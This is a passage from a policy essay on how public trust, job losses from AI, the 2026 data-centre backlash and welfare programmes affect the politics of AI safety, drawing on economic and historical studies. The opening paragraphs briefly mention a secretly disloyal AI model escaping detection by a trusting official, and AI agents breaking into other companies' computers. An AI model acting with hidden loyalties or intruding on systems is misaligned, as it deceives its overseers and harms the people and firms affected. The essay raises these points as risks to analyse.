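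High trust can also be dangerous. Two-thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. People under strain at work were more likely to use AI carelessly, so trust was not the only reason. Still, someone who trusts a system completely has little reason to check it. If an official relied on a secretly disloyal model of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe, his confidence would help it escape detection. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the fall in trust since 2022 may be healthy, because people have now seen AI make errors.

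In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so public confidence is not a reliable sign of good safeguards. The right to withhold their data would make 86% more willing to trust an AI system, the highest share for any measure in the survey. Checks by an independent third party ranked last, at 74%. A company that cared only about its reputation might start with a privacy setting, which would not stop its AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers.

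## Could job losses from AI turn politics against safety?

Controls on AI have to survive elections, so the way people vote matters at least as much as what they tell pollsters about trust. Some supporters of the social-foundations view fear that economic loss will lead voters to undo those controls. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI takes people's jobs or lowers their pay and standing.
2. The losses fall heavily on particular places or groups.
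3. The people affected turn against the politicians in office and the experts who advise them.
4. Politics becomes so volatile that no government can keep a careful AI policy in force.

Research on earlier economic shocks gives good evidence that concentrated losses change politics. It says much less about the last step.

### Imports, robots and threshing machines

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories closed. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied the political effects in *Importing Political Polarization?*. They divided the American mainland into local labour markets and used the industries people worked in to estimate each market's exposure to Chinese competition. Because a change in American demand could have affected both imports and votes, they counted only the import growth that came from China's increasing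 ability to export. They compared a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

From 2002 to 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 23 points. The Republican share of the vote barely changed overall, but the party seems to have gained votes in close districts, where a few points can decide the seat. Moderates lost ground, while conservative Republicans became more likely to win in exposed areas with a non-Hispanic white majority and liberal Democrats became more likely to win in other exposed areas. Donations from the left and the right also grew faster in exposed districts, but donations from the middle showed no clear change.

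Automation can have similar effects. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. They didn't rely on current jobs because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop. According to Bocconi University, where all three work, support for the radical right was 3.5 points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, while average support was only about 5%. The link remained after they allowed for other known influences, such as hostility to immigration.

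The earlier paper *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) also found that people more exposed to automation were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. This is fairly direct evidence that automation can damage confidence in institutions, although satisfaction is not quite the same as trust, and the paper did not cover attitudes towards scientists or other experts.

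The most violent response to a new machine came from farm workers in England. In the Captain Swing riots, which began in 1830, they and local craftsmen burned barns, broke machines and attacked the authorities in more than 3,000 incidents. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth (2020) gathered records on 9,674 parishes for *Rage against the Machines*. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6% of those without one.

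This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy clay had been no calmer than others before 1830, but farmers there bought fewer machines, and those parishes then had fewer riots. Using this method, Caprettini and Voth estimated that each additional machine caused more than six extra riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple analysis. They attribute part of this difference to their incomplete records of machines, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

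### What these shocks leave open about AI

None of these studies examined whether angry voters weaken safety rules. The nearest evidence concerns trade. Autor and colleagues cite Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), who found that members of Congress from districts hurt by Chinese imports became more likely to vote for trade barriers, regardless of party. Their votes on other subjects did not change systematically. If politicians responded to AI in the same way, by opposing what had hurt their voters, they would restrict it and might have little reason to repeal rules on dangerous models.

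The political effects of job losses can take years to appear. Imports surged after 2001, but the districts exposed to them did not become more likely to elect Republicans until 2010, and the effect lasted at least until 2016. Threshing machines had been spreading quickly for about 20 years when a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped set off the riots. Calm after the first job losses from AI would therefore not be strong evidence that politics will stay calm.

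The response also depends on whether people can find other work. In parishes near industrial towns, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in parishes farther away. Caprettini and Voth point out that recent technologies have generally spread more gradually than threshing machines, affected a smaller part of the workforce and created skilled jobs. Advanced AI might resemble the threshing machine in all three respects. If it matched people at most cognitive work, it could also do many of the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take.

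Robots mainly replaced factory workers, whereas AI may first affect graduates and office staff, who often vote differently. Even people who lose work to robots may not inevitably turn to the right. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of trade unions partly explains this shift. White and non-white areas also responded differently to Chinese imports, which suggests that the same economic shock can push voters in opposite directions.

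### Jobs in late 2026

AI has not yet caused job losses in the United States on the scale of those caused by Chinese imports. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

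The 19% measures how far employment in exposed occupations fell relative to the others, so it does not mean that almost a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. A 15% fall in exposed occupations and a 5% rise in the others would produce the same gap. The gap can also grow without any dismissals, if companies hire fewer beginners.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics attacked the original version of this research as soon as it appeared in August 2025. One reason for doubt is timing. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. Interest rates had already been rising for months, which gave technology companies another reason to hire less. Higher rates cannot easily explain why the gap has kept widening since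 August 2025, but causes other than AI may still have contributed. Brookings, an American think tank, considers research on AI and the labour market to be at a very early stage.

Forecasts of job losses from AI differ much more than the data do. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread through the economy over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work before they can make good use of it. For the same reason, factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors. The evidence so far fits the early years of either forecast. A gap among experienced workers, or a rise in general unemployment concentrated in exposed occupations, would support Amodei's forecast.

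The political effects may differ from those of factory closures even if the gap among young workers keeps growing. A closed factory harms a whole town, including its shops and tax revenue, and everyone can see the cause. Young people who cannot get a first job in customer service or programming live in many places, and few can know whether AI was the reason they were rejected.

### The backlash of 2026

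Many Americans have turned against the AI industry even without mass unemployment. They have mainly opposed the data centres that supply its compute. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or temporary halts on construction before the midterm elections of November 2026, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). On election day, voters in dozens of communities approved more.

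Reports differ on how many measures passed. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 40 of 41 did, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 successful measures, almost half of them in Ohio. Both describe a nearly complete defeat for the industry. But most of these contests were small. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), a count by an advocacy group, puts the total at about 266,000 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. Communities where opposition was already strong were probably also more likely to hold a vote.

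National surveys are better evidence of how widespread the opposition is. The article in Talking Points Memo, which first appeared on the academic news site The Conversation, describes a survey about data centres that the researchers conducted in August. Of the 1,000 American adults surveyed, 65% opposed construction in their own community, as did 52% of Republicans. When people explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% higher utility bills. The researchers did not report job losses as a reason.

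Some campaigners think jobs matter more than these answers suggest. In Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, says that data centres represent voters' fear that AI will replace them. His role gives him an interest in linking opposition to data centres with worries about AI. But he may be partly right, since residents can vote against a data centre more easily than against software.

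Democrats won control of Congress, along with the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which they had not held for decades. Several of the winners had campaigned for a halt to data-centre construction. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. But voters can name several major factors, and Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, high fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more. In a pre-election poll in Wisconsin, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy (The Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*).

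In the August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This does not show which came first. Some people may have chosen a candidate because of their view on data centres, while others may have adopted their candidate's view.

The election still supports part of the argument about job losses, because voters punished politicians they associated with AI. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, lost to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers". But hostility to AI came before large job losses, and it mostly benefited candidates who wanted stricter rules. Better unemployment insurance also wouldn't help families worried about their water supply or electricity bills.

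### Could hostility make AI safer?

Public anger could help safety by persuading politicians to regulate AI. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear these voters more than the industry's campaign money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that after the election Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, treated economic fears and safety as one cause when he called for the new majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

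Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state laws on AI in California and Colorado, won seats in the House. Both had help from Public First, a group that favours stricter regulation and receives money from Anthropic. Ten of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, a rival group that wants light regulation, backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its report, with two races uncalled. That record looks better than it is, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats and some winners may not follow its agenda. After the group had spent more than $2 million on his campaign, Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, supported state regulation that its funders opposed.

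Winning elections does not guarantee new laws. A bill needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto it. Leading the Future can therefore block a bill by keeping 41 senators on its side, while Public First needs a House majority, 60 senators and the president's consent to pass one.

Hostility might also help by slowing AI down, which would give hospitals, power companies and vaccine makers longer to prepare. An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* offers some historical support for this. It reported that for decades after the Swing riots, farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly and inventors there took out fewer patents. Caprettini and Voth left this claim out of the published article, so it is weaker evidence than their findings on the riots.

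Local bans may not slow the most dangerous work. Analysts cited by The Free Press Journal expect tighter regulation and think some projects will move to other states. If bans did make compute scarce, a developer could keep training its best model and cut back on service to ordinary customers, as companies do in Barak's outline of a failed transition. It could also build abroad, where American inspectors would have less authority, though Trump has threatened to penalise companies that do so. A vote in Ohio would not limit Chinese developers in the same way.

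### Useful, symbolic and harmful responses

Whether anger over job losses makes AI safer depends largely on how politicians respond. The measures they are most likely to adopt would affect different parts of the problem.

| Response | What it changes directly | Likely effect on dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Local ban on data centres | Where companies build | Small if they can build elsewhere |
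| National halt to construction | How much compute American companies can add | Could slow the frontier, but also encourage building abroad |
| Limits on replacing workers with AI | How employers use AI | Small, since a dangerous model needs no employer |
| Compulsory tests before release | Which models companies may sell | Large if the testers are competent and can block a release |

In Texas, for example, the response was at least partly symbolic. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to become the centre of AI development, but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, Nazzaro and Frazin report. The state later closed its automatic permit system. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, had said the pause was "in name only".

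Anger can also lead to policies that increase danger. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German government shut eight reactors within months. Power companies replaced part of the lost electricity by burning coal, and air pollution from coal kills far more people than nuclear power does. Banning AI models that help defenders find flaws in their software would be a similar mistake if criminals could still use open-weight models.

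The American response to thalidomide was much better. In 1961, doctors discovered that this sedative was causing severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it because the manufacturer had not proved that it was safe. Congress was already considering a bill on medicines, and in 1962 it passed a law requiring companies to prove that a new medicine worked before selling it. Public anger over the scandal helped the bill pass, but officials and legislators had already done much of the preparation, and an agency with the necessary expertise could enforce the law.

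AI regulators are less well prepared. Wiener's California law already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so Congress has a text to start from. But a federal agency would need testers the government has not yet hired before it could reliably judge whether a frontier model was safe. Many safety experts also have financial and personal ties to the companies they want to regulate. Anthropic has given money to Public First, for example, and voters who distrust the whole industry may distrust the group's proposals too.

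The legal form of a control affects how well it would survive a change in the political mood. Trump ended Biden's reporting rules with a signature, and a future president could abandon the White House accord just as easily. An act of Congress would be much more secure, because the Senate rules that make it hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. But a badly designed act would be just as hard to correct, so it is risky to wait until after a disaster or a wave of layoffs to draft one, even though it may have the best chance of passing then.

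## Does a stronger welfare state calm politics and build trust?

Politicians could try to prevent public anger over lost jobs by protecting people's incomes. Supporters of the social-foundations view expect that people who lose less income will have less reason to riot or vote for extremists. They also think these people may come to trust the state and one another, and so cooperate in an emergency. A government could achieve either result without the other. For example, good pensions might keep pensioners from protesting without giving them any confidence in the health ministry.

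### When governments cut spending

The longest record of how public spending affects unrest covers 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported in these countries. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when government spending was growing as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), 2.7 when spending fell by more than 3% of GDP, and about four when it fell by 5% or more. Moderate cuts brought no increase in unrest, and tax rises had little effect.

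A recession can cause both protests and budget cuts, so Ponticelli and Voth estimated the effect of a cut in two ways. First, they compared each country with itself over time, adjusting for economic growth, population and type of government. A cut of 2.5% of GDP was associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people that year, compared with an average of 0.72. Their standard error implies a 95% interval from about zero to 0.32. Second, they used only the part of each cut that they could predict from neighbouring countries' budgets the year before, because governments tend to copy their neighbours and a neighbour's old budget should have little other effect on protests at home. With this method, they estimated that the same cut caused 1.7 more incidents, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.2.

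The second estimate is ten times the first. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would make the first estimate too low. But it would be unwise to rely on the larger estimate alone, because neighbours' budgets are only a moderately good predictor and nearby countries share more than trends in budget policy.

The incidents were also mostly demonstrations, riots and strikes, not coups. A peaceful gathering of 100 people was enough to count as a demonstration, and such protests are a normal part of democracy. Ponticelli and Voth cite other research finding that governments do not usually lose votes after cutting spending. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether voters would replace a government that was careful about AI with a reckless one.

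Some of the protests began before the cuts took effect. In November 1995, the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented parliament with a plan for large cuts, and most of that year's protests against austerity followed within weeks. In 1994, Italian unions resisted cuts to pensions and benefits that the government had scheduled for 1995. People were reacting to losses they expected, so a government may prevent some unrest just by promising not to cut benefits, if people believe the promise.

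Welfare cuts may have led Britain to leave the European Union. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer (2019) examined all British elections since 2000, along with surveys that followed the same people over time. The people and places most exposed to the cuts that began in 2010 became more likely to support the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU. Exposed individuals also became more dissatisfied with politics. Fetzer concludes that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without austerity. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so the cuts could have decided the result even if they changed only about one vote in 50.

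A post also called *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), on a Columbia University statistics blog, finds Fetzer's argument fairly convincing but offers two other explanations. The places that suffered most from the cuts may already have been moving towards the far right. Or economic trouble may have caused Brexit by changing the mood of the whole country, in which case protecting the worst-hit districts would not have been enough to prevent it.

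All this evidence concerns cuts. It does not follow that a new benefit would make a country calmer than it was before.

### Who gets the money and who is angry

Countries that already have generous benefits offer a more direct test. In *Welfare state policies and far right party support*, Vlandas and Halikiopoulou studied voters in 14 western European countries, using seven rounds of a European survey from 2002 to 2014. They paired each at-risk group with the benefit meant for it, such as unemployed people with unemployment benefit, and estimated how likely each group was to vote for a far-right party.

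| Group | Where the benefit is least generous | Where it is most generous |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Nearly 25%, compared with under 15% of employed people | No difference from employed people |
| Retired people | About 27%, compared with 25% of others | Less likely than others |
| Disabled or permanently ill people | More likely than others | Almost no difference |
| People with children | Slightly more likely than others | Less likely than others |

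The percentages look too high, since Anelli, Colantone and Stanig put average support for the radical right at only about 5% in a similar set of countries. The gaps between groups are more informative. The gap is large for unemployed people but small for pensioners and parents.

Vlandas and Halikiopoulou also studied rules that prevent a loss rather than compensate for it. Both permanent and temporary workers were less likely to vote for the far right where the law made dismissal harder. Minimum wages made no clear difference to the gap in far-right voting between low earners and everyone else.

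These are correlations across only 14 countries, which differ in much more than their benefits. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou add that a policy might calm the people it helps but annoy others, such as voters who object to immigrants receiving benefits. On average, though, more generous unemployment, sickness and family benefits went with less support for the far right among voters as a whole, so any such annoyance did not cancel the calming effect.

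In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, Gingrich (2019) reached a less hopeful conclusion about the workers most like those AI might replace. She combined 20 rounds of an international survey to see how people exposed to technological change voted. They were more likely than others to support right-wing populists, and also the mainstream left. Early retirement schemes, larger public services and stricter labour laws made little difference. Where spending and labour laws did matter, these workers voted more for populists of both left and right.

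The two studies may disagree because one looked at unemployed people and the other at workers exposed to automation, many of whom still have jobs. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* describes research by Thomas Kurer in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom that separates the two groups. Workers who lost or left routine jobs leaned towards left-wing parties and were between 6% and 15% more likely not to vote. Those who kept their jobs turned to the populist right.

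If Kurer is right, unemployment benefit goes to people who are mostly withdrawing from politics and does nothing visible for their colleagues who still have jobs. An office worker who expects AI to take her job in two years receives no payment now. The promise of future help may make her feel safer, but only if she believes the government will still provide it by then. Welfare can therefore calm people who fear losing their jobs only to the extent that they already trust the state.

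### The compensation argument

Economists have made a broader case for welfare by looking at trade. Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found that countries more exposed to international trade tend to have larger governments, whether they are rich or poor. He explains this as insurance. In a country that depends on copper exports, a fall in the copper price can ruin miners and shopkeepers, but teachers and pensioners paid by the state still have an income to spend. The relationship was strongest where export prices swung most sharply relative to import prices. In the working paper of the same title, once Rodrik accounted for such risks, openness to trade no longer predicted larger government by itself.

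The compensation argument builds on this finding. Trade makes a country richer overall but harms some of its people, who can vote to stop it. A government that insures them against the harm can keep the gains from trade. Fetzer draws the same lesson from Brexit and calls globalisation and the welfare state complements, meaning each works better with the other. On this reasoning, a government that wants the benefits of AI should insure the workers it replaces.

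Country size may be a simpler explanation for Rodrik's correlation. Alesina and Wacziarg (1998), in *Openness, country size and government*, showed that small countries both trade more and spend a larger share of GDP on public services. A small country cannot make everything it needs, and it has fewer taxpayers to pay for a parliament and a tax office. Its government might therefore be relatively large even if nobody wanted insurance. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) proposes that trade is correlated with larger government only in democracies with volatile export prices. That would support Rodrik's explanation but limit it to those democracies, because people who want insurance need a way to make the government provide it.

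Even if Rodrik is right about why governments grew, his finding does not show that the spending kept voters in favour of trade. The argument is also hard to apply to safety, because voters who accept disruption in return for compensation do not necessarily support controls on AI. Much of the pressure for regulation in the 2026 elections came from hostility to the industry, so voters with secure incomes might be content to let developers go faster.

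### Does help from the state make people more willing to cooperate?

In an emergency, people would need to stay calm, and some would also have to take risks for others. The United States in the Second World War provides unusually good evidence on whether state help makes people more willing to take such risks. Before 1933, the federal government's non-military spending was less than 1% of GDP, and most Americans dealt with it only through the post office. President Roosevelt's New Deal then created public jobs, supported farmers, refinanced mortgages and introduced old-age pensions. In *New Deal, New Patriots*, Caprettini and Voth (2023) examined whether people who had benefited did more for their country during the war.

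Counties that received more New Deal grants per person had more military volunteers, although the difference was modest. Caprettini and Voth found that a county at the 75th percentile of grants per person had between 6 and 15 more volunteers than one at the 25th, an increase of 3.4% to 8.5% on the median of 176. That range reflects different methods of calculation and is not a statistical interval. People in counties with more grants also bought more war bonds and won more medals. In records for 12 million men, those employed by the New Deal's public works programme were more likely to volunteer. But farm labourers were less likely to volunteer in areas where farmers received a lot of support, because the government paid farmers to leave land unused and the labourers lost work.

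Poorer counties may have received more grants and also had more men for whom the army was the best job available. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at farm support that counties received because of a drought or because their member of Congress sat on the agriculture committee. That support also led to more volunteering. Droughts before 1933, when farmers got little help, did not. The effect was no greater in places that had voted heavily for Roosevelt, so the volunteers were probably not just acting out of gratitude to him.

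Volunteering for a war is much more dangerous than wearing a mask, and closer to what nurses and lorry drivers would have to do in a severe epidemic. But Americans in the 1930s were receiving federal help for the first time, and citizens of a modern welfare state may be less impressed by an increase in a benefit they already take for granted.

In a more recent test, Finland's government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, with no conditions, and let them keep the money if they found work. The payment was about equal to basic unemployment benefit after tax, so the main change for those without work was that they no longer had to satisfy officials to receive it. In telephone interviews at the end of 2018, recipients rated their trust in other people and in politicians about half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than a comparison group did. About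 600 recipients and 1,000 others answered, so the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points, assuming a typical spread of answers.

That interval accounts only for chance, and the experiment had larger problems. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group took part in the survey, and recipients who were pleased with the payment may have been the most willing to answer. Nobody had asked either group about trust before the payments began. In January 2018, the government began cutting benefits for unemployed people who were not looking for work actively enough. This rule covered more of the comparison group than of the recipients, so part of the gap may reflect a loss of trust in the comparison group.

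A larger payment in the United States had no comparable effect. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, by David Broockman and colleagues, reports on an experiment that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The money did not make people more active in politics, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the gap in voting between richer and poorer Americans. Recipients' political preferences, trust in government and support for democracy also changed little.

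Because the experiment assigned the payments at random, it is a strong test of what extra income does, but a weak test of what a welfare state does, since OpenResearch's *Key Findings* notes that the money came from non-profit organisations. Recipients therefore had no reason to think better of the government. The three results would be consistent with each other if trust depended less on the amount of money than on who provides it and how they treat the recipient, but the Finnish result is too fragile to establish this.

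### Which came first, trust or welfare?

In Denmark and Sweden, benefits are generous and most people trust one another, but this does not show that the benefits created the trust. Andreas Bergh and Christian Bjørnskov argued in 2011 that the trust came first. A generous welfare state is easy to cheat, so voters will pay for one only if they expect most people to work when they can and to claim benefits honestly.

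Nobody surveyed trust before welfare states existed, so Bergh and Bjørnskov estimated it from winter temperatures, whether a country is a monarchy, and whether its main language lets speakers leave out pronouns. These traits are either older than the welfare state or ones that welfare policy could not have changed. Across 77 countries, those with higher estimated trust had higher public spending. The method depends on the doubtful assumption that these traits affect public spending only through trust. The cold monarchies of northern Europe also share a Protestant history and became literate early, and either might have led them to build large welfare states.

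In *All for All* (2005), Bo Rothstein and Eric Uslaner argued that policy can create trust if programmes are universal and officials run them fairly. A universal benefit goes to everyone in a broad category, such as all parents, while a means-tested one goes only to people who can show that they are poor. A parent claiming a universal child benefit only has to prove that she has a child. To claim a means-tested benefit, she has to disclose her savings, and perhaps who lives with her, to an official who may suspect her of lying. Her neighbours may suspect her too, because they pay for a benefit they do not get. Rothstein and Staffan Kumlin found in Swedish surveys that people who had dealt with means-tested programmes trusted others less than similar people who had not. People who need such programmes may already have had less reason to trust others, although the researchers tried to allow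 for this.

A badly run welfare programme can do damage. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraudulently claiming an income-based childcare benefit, and often demanded large repayments for small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The main argument for means-testing is that it gives more to those who need it. If a government divided $100 billion among 250 million adults, each would get $400. If it divided the same sum among five million people who had lost their jobs, each would get $20,000. Taxes can recover some of the money from richer recipients of a universal benefit, but the government still has to raise the full amount first.

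Unemployment insurance avoids part of this dilemma, because anyone who has paid in, rich or poor, can claim after losing a job. A scheme only for people who lost their jobs to AI would not have that advantage, because an official would have to decide whether AI was the cause, and often even the employer may not know. Two colleagues dismissed in the same week could get different decisions, and the one turned down would have good reason to think the system unfair.

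Rothstein and Uslaner fear that countries with low trust are stuck, because people who think officials are corrupt will not support a universal programme run by those officials. The New Deal suggests that a country can escape. It began after the Depression had undermined Americans' trust in their economic and political system, and Caprettini and Voth cite historians who think the New Deal helped to overcome an old suspicion of federal power. But unemployment had reached 25% before Roosevelt took office. If a low-trust country needs a crisis of that size before it will build a welfare state, help will come too late for the first people to lose their jobs.

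### What could change within five years

The New Deal began in 1933 and the United States entered the war in December 1941, so the rise in volunteering had about eight years to develop. Some effects take longer. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that cash payments to American families did not change how much the parents voted, but made children from the poorer families more likely to vote as adults.

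Over five years, a new benefit could plausibly raise recipients' trust by anywhere from nothing to the half point seen in Finland. If a fifth of adults received the benefit and their trust rose by half a point, the national average would rise by a tenth of a point. That would leave a low-trust country far below the Danish level in Bollyky and colleagues' scenario.

Governments can affect unrest much faster, mainly by not making it worse. In France and Italy, the protests followed an announcement within weeks. Job losses from AI could lead a government to make a similar announcement, because they would reduce income tax revenue just as more people claimed benefits. A government that secured the money in advance would be less likely to cut benefits when more people needed them, and secure funding may do more for stability than a larger benefit without reliable funding.

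None of these studies comes close to showing that welfare is necessary for a safe transition. Four protests or strikes a year strain a democracy but do not destroy it. Even if austerity caused Brexit, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute seven years after the referendum, and the institute has become one of the leading public bodies that test frontier models. The evidence supports the weaker claim that welfare helps, and it is stronger for welfare's effect on unrest and extremist voting than for its effect on trust.

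However, none of the shocks in these studies took away the incomes of a large share of skilled workers within a few years. If AI did, people might be unable to afford to follow emergency orders, like many Peruvians during the lockdown. Welfare could then become necessary regardless of its effect on gratitude or anger.

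## What would the proposed welfare programmes do, and what would they cost?

In 2026, AI companies and members of Congress published several plans for replacing incomes that people lose to AI. The plans differ mainly in whom they would pay: people who have lost a job, people with low incomes, or everyone. That choice affects the total cost far more than the size of each payment does.

OpenAI released its plan in April as a 13-page paper. The paper's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In June, Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework with separate recommendations for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and unprecedented levels.

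### Benefits that rise automatically

Both companies want a safety net that can expand without an emergency vote in Congress. In OpenAI's version, as The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes it, the government would set thresholds in advance for the number of jobs lost to AI. Unemployment benefit and wage insurance would rise when losses passed a threshold and fall once conditions stabilised. This would let legislators debate the design before a crisis.

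Job losses caused by AI are hard to identify, so they would make an unreliable trigger. Anthropic would rely mainly on the overall unemployment rate, which statisticians already measure every month. Since 1970, the US Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that these extensions can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency ones. It suggests a single automatic rule for all states.

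Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a bill in 2026 that would provide 52 weeks of unemployment benefits, instead of the usual maximum of 26, if unemployment reached 8.5% (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). Wyden had already tried in 2023 to tie longer benefits to economic conditions (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance*, 2023), so the case for this reform does not depend on a forecast about AI.

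The overall unemployment rate can fail to reflect AI's first effects, which may fall on young workers like those Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. A graduate who cannot find a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance because she has no record of earnings. Anthropic proposes supporting people like her after a period of documented job search, but lists this among its measures for 10% unemployment.

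A trigger based on occupations might work better. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects, which will report in 2027. One recipient, the Progressive Policy Institute, will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out after broad changes in an occupation. Officials would have to show, for example, that demand for translators had collapsed, but not that a particular translator had lost her job because of AI.

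They would need better data for this. A bill by Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd would have the Department of Labor collect figures on AI's effects on the workforce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft support the bill, but companies could decline to take part, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. The firms that replaced the most workers might be the least willing to report it. A separate bill by Warner and Josh Hawley would make major companies report layoffs related to AI.

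### Topping up low earnings

If wage insurance covered half the fall in a worker's pay, someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year for a limited period. Workers would therefore lose less by quickly accepting a lower-paid job. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, through lower spending on unemployment benefit and higher income tax receipts. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance only helps people who find another job, so it would do little for workers whom AI had made unemployable at any reasonable wage.

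A negative income tax would pay people with low incomes whether or not they had lost a job. Jacobs and Imas of Google DeepMind included one in the phased strategy they proposed in 2026. The government would guarantee an amount *G* and reduce it by a fraction *t* of a person's earnings *y*, so the person would receive *G* − *ty* until the payment reached zero. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 50%, a person who earned $10,000 would get $7,000, for a total of $17,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $24,000.

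How the government withdraws support matters more if AI pushes wages down. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), an economic model of AI agents and employment, includes support that shrinks with each hour a person works. This is equivalent to a negative income tax only while wages stay fixed. Suppose a worker loses $5 of support for each hour she works and pays 20% tax on her wages. At $20 an hour, she loses 45 cents of each extra dollar she earns. At $10 an hour, she loses 70 cents under the same rules. Reducing support by a fixed share of earnings would avoid this increase.

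### Giving people a share of the profits

Trammell and Ho point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that even if many well-paid jobs remain, a much larger share of income may go to the owners of capital, which would tend to increase inequality. Several proposals would therefore make the public part-owners of the AI industry.

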